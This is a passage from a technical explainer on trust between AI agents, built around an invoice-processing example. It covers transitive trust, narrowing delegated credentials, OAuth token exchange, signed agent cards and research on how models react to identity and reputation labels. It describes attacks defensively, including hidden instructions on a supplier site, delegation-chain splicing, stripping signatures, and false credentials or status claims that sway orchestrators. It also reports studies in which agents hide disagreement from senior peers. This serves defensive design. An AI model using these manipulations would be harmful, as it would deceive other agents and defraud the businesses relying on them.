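Quillbrook might pass work on to agents the company has never heard of. Jøsang allowed trust to pass from one party to the next as long as the scopes match. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in the 1996 workshop paper *Why isn't trust transitive?*, raise the more basic objection that if trust passes along automatically, B can add to the parties A trusts without A's consent, and possibly without A's knowledge. If Quillbrook hired a subcontractor to read scanned invoices, for example, the company would automatically trust that subcontractor from then on.

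*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which an honest recommendation misleads even though the scopes match. Bob trusts Carol to service his car and recommends her to Alice, who also needs a car serviced. Carol did excellent work for Bob because she fancies him, so Alice gets a worse deal, although Bob was right to trust Carol. Similarly, an agent's good record with a large client may be very weak evidence of how it will treat a small one.

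He also shows where an attempted proof of transitivity goes wrong. Let "A trusts B about X" mean that if A believes B has said X, then A believes X. Suppose that A trusts B, that B trusts C, and that C tells A that X is true. A might reason as follows:

1. If B knew what C had said, B would believe X, because B trusts C.
2. B is competent, so whatever B would believe is probably right.
3. Therefore X is probably true, and A should believe C.

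This argument would work even if B were a liar, which suggests something is missing. The error is in the first step, because C saying X to A doesn't mean C would have said X to B.

In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's secret key and has to decide in an emergency whether to publish or destroy it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of digits. Bob knows from an earlier arrangement that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now falsely believes that the digits are Bob's key, even though Bob was right to trust Carol and never said anything to Alice.

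Agents could produce the same confusion without any secrecy. Suppose Quillbrook's subcontractor returns "OK" for each invoice, and the two operators have agreed that this means the scan was legible. The orchestrator may take the "OK" to mean that somebody has checked the bank details.

Reliance, unlike trust, passes along the chain. If the orchestrator relies on Quillbrook and Quillbrook relies on a subcontractor, the orchestrator relies on the subcontractor too, even if it has no information about that subcontractor. Christianson distinguishes reliance from trust because one can rely on people and still check their work. The company could compare every account number with its own supplier records before paying, and this check works equally well no matter how many agents have handled the invoice.

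### Discounting each link

A simple compromise is to let trust pass along but reduce it at every link. If each link is worth 0.9, four links are worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

If each agent has a 0.9 probability of handling its part correctly, and the agents make mistakes independently, a chain of four agents has a 0.66 probability of getting an invoice right. An orchestrator that requires a probability of at least 0.8 would accept a chain of two agents (0.81) but reject a chain of three (0.73).

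The figure of 0.66 assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, because agents that run on the same model tend to find the same invoices difficult. The chain is right 90% of the time if all four agents fail on exactly the same 10% of invoices, but only 60% of the time if no two fail on the same invoice.

So shared weaknesses can make a chain more reliable than the discount suggests, as long as every agent has its own part to do. They do much more damage when the agents are supposed to catch each other's errors:

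| | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents in a chain do their part correctly | 66% | 90% |
| All four checkers miss the same faulty invoice | 0.01% | 10% |

In the second row, each checker misses 10% of faulty invoices. Someone who counted four copies of one model as four independent checks would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

A shared operator or data source causes a similar problem. If one company runs all four agents, it can make them all approve a false invoice. Four agents from different companies will also agree on the wrong bank account if they all look it up in the same falsified supplier record.

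The average success rate is even less useful against attackers, because they choose the wording of their invoices deliberately. Someone who finds wording that fools one copy of a model can use it on every agent with that model. The chain's chance of handling an invoice with that wording correctly may be close to zero, whatever its usual success rate.

### Credentials that can only narrow

A relying agent doesn't have to estimate the trustworthiness of a whole chain if it can check what the principal actually authorised. A delegated credential is a signed record of that permission. A delegation would work roughly like this:

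1. The principal proves their identity to a service that the other parties accept, and registers the agent there.
2. The principal signs a credential that names the principal, the acting agent, the task, the limits and an expiry time.
3. When the agent hands on part of the task, the next agent gets a new credential. It may remove permissions or lower limits, but it can't add anything.
4. Before acting, the bank or other service checks the signatures, the expiry time, the identity of the agent presenting the credential, and whether the action is within every limit.

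If *S*₀ is the set of actions that the principal allowed and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the sets allowed at each later link, the third step requires

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

The last agent can therefore never do more than the principal permitted, even if every agent before it was dishonest. Trust does not need to be discounted, because this limit does not depend on predicting how the agents will behave.

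Many systems simply forward the original access token, a string of characters that works like a key. Every agent that receives it gets the same access as the first, and the bank can't tell which of them is using it. Misuse can continue until the token expires. The OpenID group documented a production system whose tokens were valid for four months, and recommends that tokens for most agent operations last only minutes.

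*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an internet standard that can replace this practice. An agent sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one for the next service. The new token can grant less access than the old one. It can also name both the user and the agent acting for them, which the standard calls delegation. The alternative is impersonation, where the token names only the user and the service can't tell that an agent is involved.

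The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues leaves the important policy choices to whoever runs the server. It allows the new token to have narrower permissions than the old one but doesn't require this. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so cancelling the old one doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. A token may list earlier agents in the chain, but a service must ignore them when it decides on access.

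*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes three tokens that build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for verifying users' identities. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It can include limits on the task, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn permission.

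| | Forwarded full-access token | OAuth token exchange | South and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for the next agent | The same as the first agent's | Whatever the server grants, which can be less | Whatever the user signs for |
| Parties the service can identify | The user only | The user and the current agent, if the token uses delegation | The user and the agent |
| Main weakness | One dishonest agent can use all of the access | Narrowing depends on the server's policy | Limits on open-ended tasks are hard to write |

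South and colleagues focus on the step from a person to an agent, but the later steps are still unsettled. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the path a task has taken. They propose six ways to do this, some of which reveal less of the path than others. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. Both documents are drafts by individuals, not standards.

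A dishonest agent might also be able to falsify the path. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed note from February 2026 written with the help of AI tools, argues that a server checks the user's token and the next agent's token separately, without checking that they belong to the same job. An agent in the middle could then combine tokens from two jobs and get a correctly signed record of a delegation that nobody intended. This seems to be a correct reading of the standard, but the attacker needs a valid token for the second agent, and a server can require the user's token to list who may act for the user. The false record would do less harm at a service that follows the rule about ignoring earlier agents, but an investigator reading the log could still blame the wrong party.

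### A $500 limit

Suppose an office manager lets an orchestrator spend up to $500 on supplies. The orchestrator asks a purchasing agent to buy printer paper, and the purchasing agent chooses a supplier and asks a payment agent to pay.

| Holder of the credential | Task | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Buy office supplies | $500 | Friday evening |
| Purchasing agent | Buy printer paper from either of two named suppliers | $200 | This evening |
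| Payment agent | Pay one invoice from Alder Paper, to the account on the invoice | $180 | In ten minutes |

An attacker who takes over the payment agent can't send $450 to their own account, because the credential covers only $180 and one account. The purchasing agent can't help by issuing a credential for $900, because the bank would see that the purchasing agent's own limit was $200. With a forwarded full-access token, the attacker could spend everything the office manager's account allowed, which might be far more than $500.

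Narrowing each credential doesn't control the total, however. The orchestrator could give one agent $300 for paper and another $300 for toner. Both limits are below $500, but together the agents can spend $600. If the orchestrator's limit is *L*, it has already spent *s*, and it passes on limits *l*₁ to *l*ₖ, the rule has to be

*s* + *l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₖ ≤ *L*.

No single credential contains enough information to check this, so someone has to keep a shared record. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves money against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. Checking and reserving happen in one step, so once $300 is reserved for paper, the toner agent can get at most $200, even if both agents ask at the same instant. The single-use credential also prevents the payment agent from paying the $180 invoice twice.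 However, every payment now depends on the shared record being available and correct.

Even if all of this works, the $180 payment can be a mistake. The office may already have plenty of paper. The purchasing agent may have chosen Alder Paper because of a hidden instruction on the supplier's website. Or the invoice may be a forgery with a thief's account number on it, in which case the credential allows payment only to the thief.

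Tighter limits reduce the loss, but they can't express everything the office manager wanted. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on resources, such as files or accounts, and limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. "Buy paper if we are running low, at a fair price" is much harder to turn into exact rules. The bank can confirm that $180 is less than $200, but not whether the same paper costs $90 elsewhere. A language model could interpret the instruction, but South and colleagues warn against relying on that alone where security matters, because the wording is ambiguous.

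## How language models weigh identity and reputation

A formula such as the beta score gives every past job a fixed weight, so anyone can calculate what one more theft would do to Quillbrook's standing. A language model has no such formula. It receives Quillbrook's name, its 4.9 rating, the company's instructions and perhaps a sample of Quillbrook's work as text in one context window, and chooses based on that text. The company can add "give little weight to star ratings" to the instructions, but it would have to test the model to find out how much that helps.

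A good test of whether a label influences a model keeps the evidence the same, changes one label and records whether the decision changes. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable, because its answer may already be set before it writes any reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's answers and reconsider. They interrupted the model after it read the other answers but before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to answer. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in a control group that reconsidered without seeing other answers. Llama-3.1-8B (52% against 35%) and Gemma-4-E4B (49% against 13%) showed the same pattern.

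These models often seem to reach an answer before writing the argument for it. If an orchestrator logs a long explanation of why it trusted Quillbrook, the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the decision.

### Its own answer or another agent's

The simplest label on a text shows whether the model wrote it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how this label affects multi-agent debate. In this kind of debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer wins. The agents in the study were copies of one model, and each saw one peer's answer. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded how often the agent switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

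High conformity doesn't prove bias, because the peer may have had the better answer. Choi and colleagues therefore model the agent as having some confidence *a* in its own answer and *b* in the peer's, to which the labels add weights *u* for "yours" and *v* for "your peer's". If *T* is the total over all possible answers, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b* − *a*) + (*v* − *u*)] / *T*.

Since the agents are copies, neither is better informed, and *b* − *a* should average zero over many questions. Any remaining gap is due to the labels. Removing them from the prompt should make *u* and *v* equal and close the gap.

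This is what happened on a set of medical questions, with some exceptions:

| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the split was close to even. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels made the agent favour its peer's answer more in 18 of the 20 combinations.

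Choi and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that anonymisation eliminates identity bias. Llama's gap changed sign but stayed about the same size, so something other than the labels must also affect the choice, perhaps the order of the answers in the prompt. Their bias measure is also the difference between the labelled and anonymised conditions, so it can't detect any bias that remains after anonymisation.

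Anonymising also makes an agent miss some good corrections, because it defers less to its peer. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which a wrong peer talked a correct agent out of its answer fell by a relative 64.3%, and the rate at which a correct peer fixed a wrong agent's answer fell by a relative 14.9%. Because the agents are copies, a correct agent should face a wrong peer as often as a wrong agent faces a correct one. Anonymising therefore gives more correct answers overall unless corrections were originally more than 0.643 / 0.149 ≈ 4.3 times as frequent as harmful switches, which seems unlikely for a model that gave way in 80% of disagreements.

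Batra and colleagues found a pull in the opposite direction, toward answers labelled as the model's own. They took a prompt containing the model's previous answer and a peer's answer, and swapped the two without changing their wording, so that the peer's text appeared as the model's own. The swap multiplied the odds of the model giving the peer's answer by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

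Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the labels made it favour its peer on all four sets of questions, and in the other it favoured whatever carried its own label. Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues let it finish reasoning first. The studies also used different questions. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. For now, an operator can assume that an author label will probably sway a model, but not in which direction.

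### Model families and colours

Most agents in a real team are not copies of each other, and some systems tell each agent which model the others run on. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families into two cooperative games. In Leader Election, the group wins if at least three quarters of the agents vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote each other out, by a two-thirds majority, until only a few remain. No agent gains by favouring its own model family, and no candidate is better than another. Each round, every agent votes and sends its vote with a short message to two agents of its choice.

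Some groups saw no family labels, some saw the true ones, and some saw false ones that put every agent in the wrong family. Each setup had 50 runs.

What the study counts is matching votes. Suppose agent A sends its vote to agent B. If B casts the same vote in the next round, that is a match. The share of A's messages to B that produce a match is the strength of the link from A to B. The researchers then use two measures:

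- The *edge density ratio* is the average link strength between agents with the same label, divided by the average between agents with different labels. Above 1 means that agents agree more within their own group.
- *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) compares the labels with the clusters that a standard algorithm finds in the network of matches. It is about 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide.

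A group counts as factional only if it passes statistical tests on both measures. Neither reflects what agents think of each other, and B might have voted that way without A's message. AMI uses the number of matches instead of the rate, so it also rises when agents mostly write to their own group.

For nine agents in three equal families, the AMI scores were:

| Condition | Leader Election | Exclusion |
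|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True labels | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False labels, clusters compared with displayed families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False labels, clusters compared with true families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The agents formed factions along the displayed family lines in all 24 experiments with true or false labels, and formed no factions in the 12 without labels. Under false labels, the clusters matched the true families well enough to pass the tests in only two experiments. In both, because of the family sizes, every member of one true family had to share a false label, so the two groupings overlapped.

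Colour labels had a similar effect. With 12 agents in equal groups playing Exclusion, the AMI was 0.67 when each family had its own colour. When the colours were shuffled, it was 0.75 for the displayed colours and −0.01 for the true families. So the agents weren't just acting on what they had learned about Qwen or Gemma in training.

The factions made the groups worse at the games. On average, groups with family labels used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

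These games may give agents little besides labels to go on, and when nine candidates are otherwise interchangeable, a label is at least a reason to pick one. Del Giudice and colleagues partly address this with a third task, in which agents discuss a difficult science question and submit the answer of the leader they elect. Factions appeared there too, and labelled groups were about 10% less likely to answer correctly. But agents still vote for a leader in that task, and all the models were fairly small. Teams with fixed roles and real work to divide may behave differently.

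An attacker that can set its own displayed label could choose the group most likely to vote with it. These games included no attacker. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators consulted a risky subagent far more often after a change of family label, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to voting.

### Professors and track records

A label can also include a claim that an agent is good at its job. Batra and colleagues told a model that a peer's answer came from either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They then measured how far this description moved the model from its own earlier answer towards the peer's.

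Their results are in logits, which are hard to picture, so the table converts them to probabilities. It starts with a model that is evenly split between the two answers when the peer has the weaker description, and shows the probability it would give the peer's answer after the change to the stronger description.

| Model | Record changes from poor to strong | Status changes from ordinary to professor |
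|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 69% |

The record mattered more than the title in all three models. All three also gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description.

That is the right order of priorities if the record is true. But the "track record" in this experiment was a few words in brackets, with no past answers to support it. An agent can write those words as easily as it can call itself a professor. The result may be more useful to a dishonest operator than to an honest one, because it suggests which false claim to make. The accuracy claim on Einstein's agent card was this kind of claim.

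### Agreeing with the boss

Status can change what an agent says as well as what it believes about others. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play colleagues who disagree about a decision, such as whether a junior researcher and a senior academic should submit a paper early. Nobody told the agents to agree or to persuade. At each turn the agent gave a public answer and an "off-the-record" one that the other agent would supposedly never see.

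The targeted agent's public and private positions differed about 3% of the time when the prompt gave no further context. The average rose to roughly 40% when the prompt added a reason why open disagreement could have bad consequences, such as dependence on the other party for a future grant. The rate varied widely between models. When the reason was the two parties' past relationship, the positions differed in 92% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% for Grok 4, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of these figures comes from 75 turns in only 15 conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

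The model's private answer may not be its real opinion. A model that plays a nervous junior colleague well should hedge in public and complain in private, and the experiment can't distinguish good acting from a disposition that would affect real work. Either way, if a company assigns one agent the role of junior analyst and asks it to review a senior agent's payments, the junior agent's approval may be less reliable than it seems. Collecting the review privately would be a simple precaution.

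An approval from an agent that has read the other reviews is also weak evidence. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters a group of three was worth, using

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Agents that reconsidered the same questions alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In the shorter three-round debates, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than they did without communication, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. If the company wants three opinions on an invoice, it should collect them before the agents talk.

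### Marking past answers

A model can do much better when it sees what other agents have done in the past. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, the answers of several other agents, and a history of how those agents had answered five earlier questions. The history didn't include the correct answers, so the model had to mark the old answers itself to find out who was reliable.

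Small models didn't learn to use a peer's track record on their own. Zhou and colleagues first trained 3-billion-parameter models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded the models only for a correct final answer. They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable peer was now wrong. If the peers had shown their reasoning, accuracy hardly changed, which means the models had been judging the current arguments and ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply (from 86.5% to 48.7% in the mildest case), so the models weren't really working out the answers independently either.

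Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It assesses the other agents and, in one version of the method, names the most trustworthy one.
2. The model sees its own assessment, the new question and the new answers, but no longer the history. It then gives a final answer.

Training rewards the model in stage 1 for naming the right agent and separately in stage 2 for a correct answer. The split matters because a model that sees everything at once can guess which agent is reliable from the current answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave both rewards to a single-stage model, it learned this shortcut, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%.

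Only the two smallest models in the main experiment, Qwen 3-4B and 8B, were trained, because the larger models followed the two-stage instructions without training. With four peers, guessing would identify the reliable one 25% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, four of the five models tested identified the reliable peer more than 90% of the time, and Qwen 3-8B did so 82% to 87% of the time. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the larger models reached 85% to 92.5%, but the small ones reached only 40% to 52.5%. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so the 40% result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

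The small models probably struggled because they couldn't tell which of the old answers were right. This is an awkward limit, since an agent most needs outside help on questions whose answers it can't check. The invoice company doesn't have to guess whether an old payment was correct, because the supplier will complain if the money didn't arrive.

The test behind these figures also made the peers unusually easy to tell apart, because one had answered every question correctly and the other three had answered every question wrongly. Agents that are right 97% and 99% of the time would be much harder to tell apart after five questions.

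Learning to trust a good record has an obvious downside, which Zhou and colleagues also measured by making the reliable peer turn wrong:

| Model and test | No history | History, reliable peer stays reliable | History, reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
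| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from a peer's good history and lost the most when that peer betrayed it. On GPQA, the history raises the score by 10 points when the trusted peer stays honest, and a betrayal lowers it by 62.5 points. Using the history therefore helps on average if the peer betrays the model on fewer than 10 / 62.5 = 16% of questions. On MMLU-Pro the limit is about 43%. These averages offer little protection if the attacker picks the question. GPT-5-mini lost less from betrayal, perhaps because it checked more of the answers itself.

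### Spotting the saboteur isn't enough

A model may know whom to distrust and still not act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur had to win over at least one honest agent to block it.

After each negotiation, every agent updated a private trust score for each of the others in one of three ways. The model could choose its own criteria, follow a rubric of five behaviours (for instance, how often a party casts a deciding vote against a deal), or count good and bad actions, with the trust score then calculated using a version of the beta score.

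The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. The best method depended on the model, but the beta score reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself significantly increase the number of deals. Agreement rates rose only when the instructions also told agents how to use the scores, with gains of up to 23 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues define the "trust-agreement gap" as the difference between the agreement rate a model achieves and the best rate it could achieve with the same scores under better instructions.

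A higher agreement rate doesn't always mean better outcomes. In the baseline runs without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning turned off reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but Sarker and colleagues reported a 67.8% rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own minimum. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone planning to put a carefully computed reputation score in an orchestrator's prompt, because the model may repeat the score correctly and then make the same decision it would have made without it.

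### Paying to check

If a model's statements about trust are unreliable, one can look at what it spends instead. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures trust by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents have to escape from a room with a four-part password, and each can solve one part. For the other parts, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Each round, it can do one of three things:

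- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself;
- volunteer a password, which frees everyone if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a script that Chen can make reliable or unreliable. Some models check a lot by default, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. Chen measures trust as the drop in checking once the model has a history with a reliable teammate.

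| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable teammate | Score with reliable teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 0.86 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checking. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was in between, but it is unclear how much weight to give it, because Chen reports it as statistically significant in the main text and as not significant in the appendix.

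Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly and came last in every scenario, partly because of the fees but more because of the rules. An agent that checks uses up its turn and can't volunteer, and if everyone checks, somebody dies. In the scenarios where the scripted teammate made mistakes, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 74% to 84% for the other models, and 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

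Chen concludes that models which form trust do better, but the table supports a slightly different reading. Models that checked less always scored higher, while the scores only loosely followed how much a model's checking dropped. GPT-5.4-mini formed only weak trust and still beat both Claude models, because it had never checked much. In a game with a reliable teammate, a model that trusted everyone blindly would do very well.

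How a model reacts to failure may matter more. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the teammate responsible, while the Claude models became more careful with the whole team. When the scripted teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that teammate. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about what it would be if Sonnet checked four agents equally. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An agent that cheats twice may therefore draw less scrutiny if it waits between attempts. Each schedule had only ten runs, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

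Chen argues from the game that compulsory maximum checking is a poor safety policy. That holds where delay is as dangerous as it is here, but the invoice company faces very different costs. Suppose a check costs *c* and always catches a bad payment, which would otherwise lose *L*. If *p* is the probability that the payment is fine, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If a check costs €2 and a diverted payment €50,000, the company should check every payment unless it is more than 99.996% sure that the payment is legitimate. For a possible loss of €100, the threshold is 98%. Late payment of an invoice is rarely life-threatening, and the company can run its checks in parallel. Chen's more modest suggestion, to measure how a model adjusts its checking before putting it in a team, seems sound whatever the costs.

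### Which decisions to leave to the model

Hiding labels works best when the label tells the model nothing about the task. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only relevant capabilities, while the orchestrating software keeps the providers' names for routing and audits. But a company can't hide everything, because a model can only learn from an agent's history if it can recognise that agent. A code such as "agent 17" that stays with one agent across jobs would allow this. Each agent should have its own code, since even a meaningless colour created factions when several agents shared it.

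The company would do better to show the model Quillbrook's last fifty invoices, marked to show which payments arrived, than a sentence about its excellent record. The orchestrator's model could then report what it finds in those invoices, and ordinary software could turn the counts into a score. Sarker and colleagues' results support dividing the work this way. They also suggest that software should enforce the score, because the models they tested often failed to use it without extra guidance. In their experiment, however, the model always made the final vote.

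This leaves an attacker two openings. Text in an invoice might cause the model to record a theft as a success, and the software would then calculate a precise score from false counts. Or every count may be accurate because Quillbrook hasn't stolen anything yet. Payment limits and checks against the company's own supplier records would work in both cases.

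## Signed identity, credentials and attestation

Fifty old invoices help the company judge Quillbrook only if the agent answering today is the one that processed them. Cryptography can partly establish this. There are four main kinds of proof, and each still requires the company to trust something.

| What the proof establishes | In the invoice example | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
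| Somebody controls a key | Whoever signed this agent card holds a certain private key | That the key is Quillbrook's and that nobody has copied it |
| An issuer made a claim about an agent | An accounting body signed a certificate for Quillbrook | The issuer's honesty, care and speed in withdrawing bad certificates |
| A machine loaded certain software | Quillbrook's server started with version 3.2 of its program | The chip, its manufacturer, and whoever approved version 3.2 |
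| A program produced a certain output | This model, given this invoice, returned this account number | The proof system, the model and the invoice |

A proof lower in the table doesn't include the ones above it. For example, a proof that a certain model read an invoice doesn't show who sent the result.

### Signing and checking an agent card

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Quillbrook's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a single character of the file changes, the check fails.

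A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled how to use it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. It signs that text with the private key and attaches the signature to the card. A short header gives the signing algorithm, an identifier for the key, and a web address where others can find the public key.
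3. The orchestrator downloads the card, removes the signature and puts the rest into the same standard form.
4. It obtains the public key and checks the signature.

The standard form is necessary because two JSON files can have identical content and different bytes. Programs also must agree on which fields to leave out. The A2A specification requires them to drop certain fields that still have their default values. At least one open-source tool kept those fields, so correctly signed cards failed its check.

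A signature protects more than the description. According to *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, someone who can alter a card can send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. An encrypted web connection already prevents most tampering between Quillbrook's server and the orchestrator. The signature matters more when the orchestrator gets the card from a directory, which could have changed it.

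A signature check is only as reliable as the source of the public key. Suppose an attacker copies Quillbrook's card, changes the service address and signs the result with their own key. The header links to the attacker's website, which hosts the matching public key. An orchestrator that follows the link will find that the signature is valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post by a software vendor, therefore recommends that the client have its own policy on which signers and algorithms it accepts, where it gets keys, and how it handles revoked keys. Ghumare warns that "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you", and this also applies to a verified card if the client doesn't know the signer.

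Signing is optional in A2A, and clients should verify a signature if there is one. An orchestrator that does only this will reject a card with a bad signature but accept the same card with no signature, so an attacker can delete the bad signature to get the card accepted. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and verifying separately, so an operator may sign cards that no client ever checks.

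Louck and colleagues found this weakness when they tested the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which lets agents sign parts of their messages but doesn't require anyone to check the signatures. Altered messages got through when the system ran without strict checking. They recommend requiring a signature on every message. For cards, the company could record that Quillbrook signs its cards and refuse any unsigned card from Quillbrook after that. Refusing all unsigned cards would be simpler, but it would shut out honest operators who haven't started signing.

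A signature also gives limited protection after a break-in. If Quillbrook's website hosts both the card and the public key, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. An orchestrator that had stored the old key would notice the change, but operators also change keys for good reasons, so someone would have to find out why the key changed.

### False cards with valid signatures

Even if the company has the right key, the signature covers the card's text but doesn't show that the text is true. Quillbrook's operator can write "99% of invoices matched", sign it and publish it without counting any invoices. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims, ranking manipulation or instructions to the orchestrator's model. Their filter for card text and a signature check therefore address different problems.

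Signing still has some value against a dishonest operator, because the operator can't easily deny a signed claim later. But this deters fraud only if the company can connect the key to a person or business it can sue, since anyone can create a new key in a fraction of a second.

Checking an agent's identity can even do harm if a language model sees the result. Mao and colleagues compared several defences for orchestrators whose subagents carried misleading labels. Attesting the subagents' identities made the risky label more credible, while hiding identity cues helped most consistently. The orchestrators were already hard to dissuade, acting on the risky response in 72% of cases on average even when another subagent contradicted it.

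This makes sense if the model treats "verified" as a general endorsement. The word should confirm only Quillbrook's identity, but the model may read it as a sign that Quillbrook is good with invoices. It would probably be safer for ordinary software to check the signatures and discard cards that fail, without telling the model that the rest passed.

### Verifiable credentials

A company that knows nothing about Quillbrook may prefer an assessment by someone who has examined it. A verifiable credential is a signed claim about an agent. The signature lets others check who issued the claim and whether anyone has altered it. Suppose an accounting body tests Quillbrook on a few thousand invoices and is satisfied with the results. The credential then goes through five steps.

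1. *Issue.* The accounting body signs a statement that identifies Quillbrook by its public key, describes what it passed, and gives an expiry date and a place to check whether the credential is still valid.
2. *Presentation.* The orchestrator sends Quillbrook a random number that it has never used before. Quillbrook returns the credential and signs the random number with its own private key.
3. *Signature check.* The orchestrator verifies the accounting body's signature on the claim and Quillbrook's signature on the random number.
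4. *Issuer check.* The orchestrator looks up whether it accepts this accounting body's word on this subject.
5. *Revocation check.* The orchestrator looks up whether the accounting body has withdrawn the credential.

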